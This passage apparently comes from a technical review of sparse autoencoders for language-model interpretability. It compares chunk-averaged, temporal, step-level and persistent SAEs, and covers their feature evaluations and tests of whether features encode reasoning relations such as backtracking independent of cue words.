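Averaging over a chunk weakens any signal that appears at only a few positions. If "wait" occurs once in a 128-token chunk and adds 10 along some direction at that position, it adds only 10/128 ≈ 0.08 to the average, while a topic that adds 1 at every position adds 1. But if "the" adds 10 along its own direction and fills 5% of positions, it adds 0.5 to the average, so Mean-Chunk may still learn features for common words.

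Cross-Chunk has a stronger reason to discard wording. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the strengths of one direction in the two chunks, measured from their mean, with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the SAE passes on a share $g$ of $w_A$, the expected errors are

$$\text{reconstructing A: } (1-g)^2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{predicting B: } (1 - 2g\rho + g^2)\,\sigma^2$$

The best choice is $g = 1$ for reconstruction and $g = \rho$ for prediction, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring chunks. Under prediction, a topic with a correlation of 0.9 keeps 90% of its strength. A word whose use in chunk A doesn't help predict its use in chunk B has a correlation of 0, so the best SAE for prediction drops it.

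Cross-Chunk favours properties that persist from one passage to the next, so it suits topics better than rules that apply briefly. If a passage backtracks once and the next passage carries out the new plan, backtracking may have a correlation near 0, and Cross-Chunk is then no more likely to keep it than to keep "wait". It does keep surface properties that last, such as markup or an author's favourite phrase.

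### Twice as many high-level features

The researchers trained five SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each had 65,536 features and was trained on the same one billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Three were the chunk-level versions, with chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The other two reconstructed single tokens. One was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, and the other was a temporal SAE, which also encourages some features to stay similar from one token to the next.

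The token-level and chunk-level SAEs differ in more than what they reconstruct. A billion tokens yield a billion training vectors for the token-level SAEs but only about five million averages for the chunk-level SAEs. The chunk-level SAEs also use about 128 features to describe some 200 tokens, while the BatchTopK SAE uses about 128 for each token.

The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary. For each feature, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read ten texts that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if one semantic or functional concept best explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough by itself. This was true of 17.2% of BatchTopK features and 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features. The 95% intervals are about 15% to 20% and 32% to 38%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The temporal SAE did no better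 than BatchTopK, at 16.8%.

These intervals don't account for mistakes by the judge, which saw only texts on which a feature fired. The judge's rubric accepts topics and classes of words as well as relations, so the result is good evidence that averaging produces broader features but weak evidence that those features encode rules.

Some of these features might appear even in a model with random weights. Words about cooking tend to occur together, so the average of their embeddings could reveal the topic. Repeating the comparison on a randomised model, as Heap and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs, would show how much of the 34.8% depends on training.

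### Backtracking without its usual words

A second experiment tested for rules more directly. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction (extending a pattern across examples). For each relation, the researchers used 400 passages to find the feature in each dictionary that best separated that relation's passages from those of the other relations and from ordinary text. They set each feature's cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents.

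The language model wrote two versions of each of the 100 remaining passages per relation. The cue-free version kept the relation but removed the words that usually signal it. The cue-only version kept words that had activated the token-level features but removed the relation.

Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the cue-free passages, which show backtracking without its usual words (95% interval roughly 56% to 75%). The features from the BatchTopK and temporal SAEs detected under 5%, which is no better than chance because the cutoff allowed them to fire on up to 5% of ordinary text.

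A combined score covers all five relations. If $R$ is the share of cue-free passages detected and $F$ the share of cue-only passages wrongly detected, the score is

$$G = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R - F = 2G - 1$$

A feature that never fires scores 50%, as does one that fires at random. The second column below follows from the first:

| Dictionary | Combined score | Cue-free detections minus cue-only false alarms |
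|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −6.8 points |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48.2 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2% to 64.0% | +18.4 to +28.0 points |

On average, the token-level features fired more often on passages with only the cue words than on passages with only the relation. The temporal SAE must have fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages, because $R$ can't be negative. Yet it had the highest recall on the original passages, so a test without rewritten texts would have ranked it first. The Joint-Chunk features did better than chance but were far from reliable detectors of the five relations.

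### How fair the cue-word test is

The rewriting puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. It removes the words that activated their features from the cue-free passages and keeps them in the cue-only passages, but it doesn't do the same for the words that activate the chunk-level features. *Beyond Token Scale* defends this choice because people searching for examples of reasoning also want those without obvious cues. That reason is reasonable for a search tool, but it leaves open whether Mean-Chunk's feature detects backtracking or a wider set of words, such as "blocked", "closed" and "detour".

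A fairer test would find the words whose removal most lowers the chunk-level feature's activation, then rewrite the passages without them. It would also include passages in which someone meets an obstacle but keeps to the original plan. These passages share much of the vocabulary of backtracking, but a feature that encodes the rule should not activate on them.

The scoring method also affects the results. A token-level feature counts as detecting a passage if it exceeds the cutoff at any one of several hundred tokens, while a chunk-level feature must exceed it on one of only a few chunks. The researchers therefore averaged the BatchTopK activations over 128-token chunks and recalibrated the cutoffs. The backtracking feature's rejection rate on cue-only passages rose by 24 points, but its detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 points. This suggests that pooling the activations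 provides some resistance to cue words without any retraining.

The search also chose only one feature per relation. A token-level dictionary might split backtracking across several features that together detect the cue-free passages, so the result under 5% shows only that the chosen feature fails.

Even with these reservations, the difference between 66% and under 5% is large, and both features come from the same layer of the same model. This suggests that token-level training may partly explain the failures Ma and colleagues found among reasoning features. The natural next test would be to run their search for counterexamples on the Mean-Chunk feature.

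### What averaging loses

A passage average can show that someone backtracks in the passage, but not where. If a rule applies at only one position, such as completing an ABA pattern on the last word, averaging over 128 tokens divides its signal by 128. A token-level dictionary is better for finding such rules.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured some of what disappears. They trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct activations averaged over one turn of a conversation. The training loss differs from Mean-Chunk's only in the term for inactive features. In one test, a language model received descriptions of the features active on a turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. In another, it chose which of two feature lists described a turn's general characteristics more completely.

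| Measure | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE, highest activation in the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn picked out of ten | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Comparisons of completeness won | 87.9% | 67.0% |

Turn-averaged features describe a turn more fully but lose details that identify it. The turn-averaged SAE's win rate depended on the judge's set-up. It won between 62.7% and 83.1% of comparisons in three set-ups, but only 49.1%, about chance, when Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer.

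One of their examples shows why a broad label still needs a counterfactual test. An assistant wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. This activated a turn-averaged feature labelled as incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's features identified only numbers and numerical reasoning. But if the model usually gets digit puzzles wrong, the feature might have this label even though it responds to any digit puzzle, whether or not the answer is correct. Changing "95" to the correct answer, "88", would test whether the feature depends on the error. Der and colleagues evaluated their features with descriptions and with prompts that encourage or suppress a trait, but neither method holds the cue words fixed while changing the rule.

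A single SAE can reconstruct both turn averages and individual tokens. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, similar to a Matryoshka SAE, in which half the features reconstruct the turn's average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its relative error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE. The SAE trained only on turn averages had an error of 1.799, worse than outputting zero.

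### Features that change slowly

Temporal SAEs keep single tokens as their target. In the original design by Bhalla and colleagues, 20% of the features form a high-level group that has to reconstruct each activation by itself, and the remaining features fill in what is missing. An additional loss makes the high-level group similar on adjacent tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be its activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ the cosine similarity. For each text in a batch, one half of this loss is

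$$-\log \frac{\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_j \exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

The other half compares the previous token with current tokens from every text. In a batch of three texts, if a token's high-level activations have a similarity of 0.9 with those of the previous token in the same text and 0.1 with those of the previous tokens in the other two, this half of the loss is 0.64. If all three similarities are 0.1, it is 1.10. Features for a lasting topic can lower this loss, but features that follow individual words change too quickly to lower it much.

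Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes on their features were better than probes on ordinary SAE features at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from. The two kinds of SAE reconstructed the activations about equally well. These results support their argument that ordinary SAEs miss semantic information that the models contain.

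A feature can change slowly from token to token without being abstract. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points, while accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10. Encouraging persistence can therefore remove the local information that many grammatical rules depend on. Their evaluation relied mainly on probes, smoothness and steering. The cue-word test in *Beyond Token Scale* gives the most direct evidence on whether features depend on wording, and a newly trained temporal SAE did worst on it.

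### Reasoning steps as the unit

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use a single step of written reasoning as the unit. An encoder reads the step and everything before it, then produces a sparse vector $z$. A decoder receives the earlier text $C$ and $z$, and has to write the step again, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C, z, t_{<i}) + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

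The decoder receives the earlier text, so $z$ needs to store only what the step adds. That includes any wording the context doesn't predict, because the loss rewards recovering the exact words $t_i$.

The results fit this. The table shows how well classifiers predicted properties of a step from its features on MATH-500. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain, so a perfect classifier would score 1.

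| Property of the step | Simple baseline | Token-level SAE, combined over the step | Step-level SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, error in tokens | 33.3 | 30.3 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| First token, perplexity | 75.0 | 18.6 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Follows logically from the context, accuracy | 55.1% | 67.4% | 71.9% to 76.6% |
| Is correct, accuracy | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% to 86.2% |

The gains are largest for length and the first token, which are surface properties. The gain for logical connection is smaller, and the token-level SAE did slightly better on correctness.

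Yang and colleagues also decoded step vectors in unrelated contexts. Language models rated the resulting text above 4.9 out of 5 for independence from the original context. This shows that the vectors leave out background information, but a vector that stored the step's exact wording could also score well. In one example, changing the dimensions that many steps share altered word choice and sentence structure, while exchanging the dimensions unique to a step altered the order of operations. A cue-word test would need to show that the dimensions unique to a step stay the same when its wording changes but its reasoning does not.

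The encoder starts from the weights of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. Its features may therefore reflect what the encoder learned while training to rewrite steps, so they are weaker evidence about what the original model represents than features trained on fixed activations.

### Letting each feature set its own timescale

All these designs decide in advance how much text some or all of their features should cover. *Priors in Time* (Lubana and Rager, 2025) instead splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents a dictionary that learns how long each feature should last. This method is more relevant to whether token features come from the model or from the dictionary's training.

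When a feature fired in an ordinary SAE for Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, the model's later activations kept some of the signal along the feature's decoder direction. The signal lasted longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. The models therefore carry information along these directions beyond the tokens on which the features fire.

Their new SAE gives each feature $j$ a state $h_j$ that combines its previous state with its activation $a_j$ on the current token:

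$$h_j(t) = a_j(t) + \lambda_j \left[h_j(t-1) - a_j(t)\right]$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states, and training sets each $\lambda_j$ to a value between 0 and 0.999. Half the state disappears after one token if $\lambda_j$ is 0.5, and after about 69 tokens if it is 0.99.

Most features became fast and behaved like ordinary local detectors, while a small minority became slow. A probe on the slowest features could identify the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels. The models evidently hold contextual information that ordinary SAEs don't make explicit. But most features stayed local even when they were free to last longer, so encoding tokens separately isn't the only reason local features are so common. The training target may be another, because Luo and colleagues also require the SAE to reconstruct every token's activation,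 and much of what distinguishes one token's activation from the next is the token itself.
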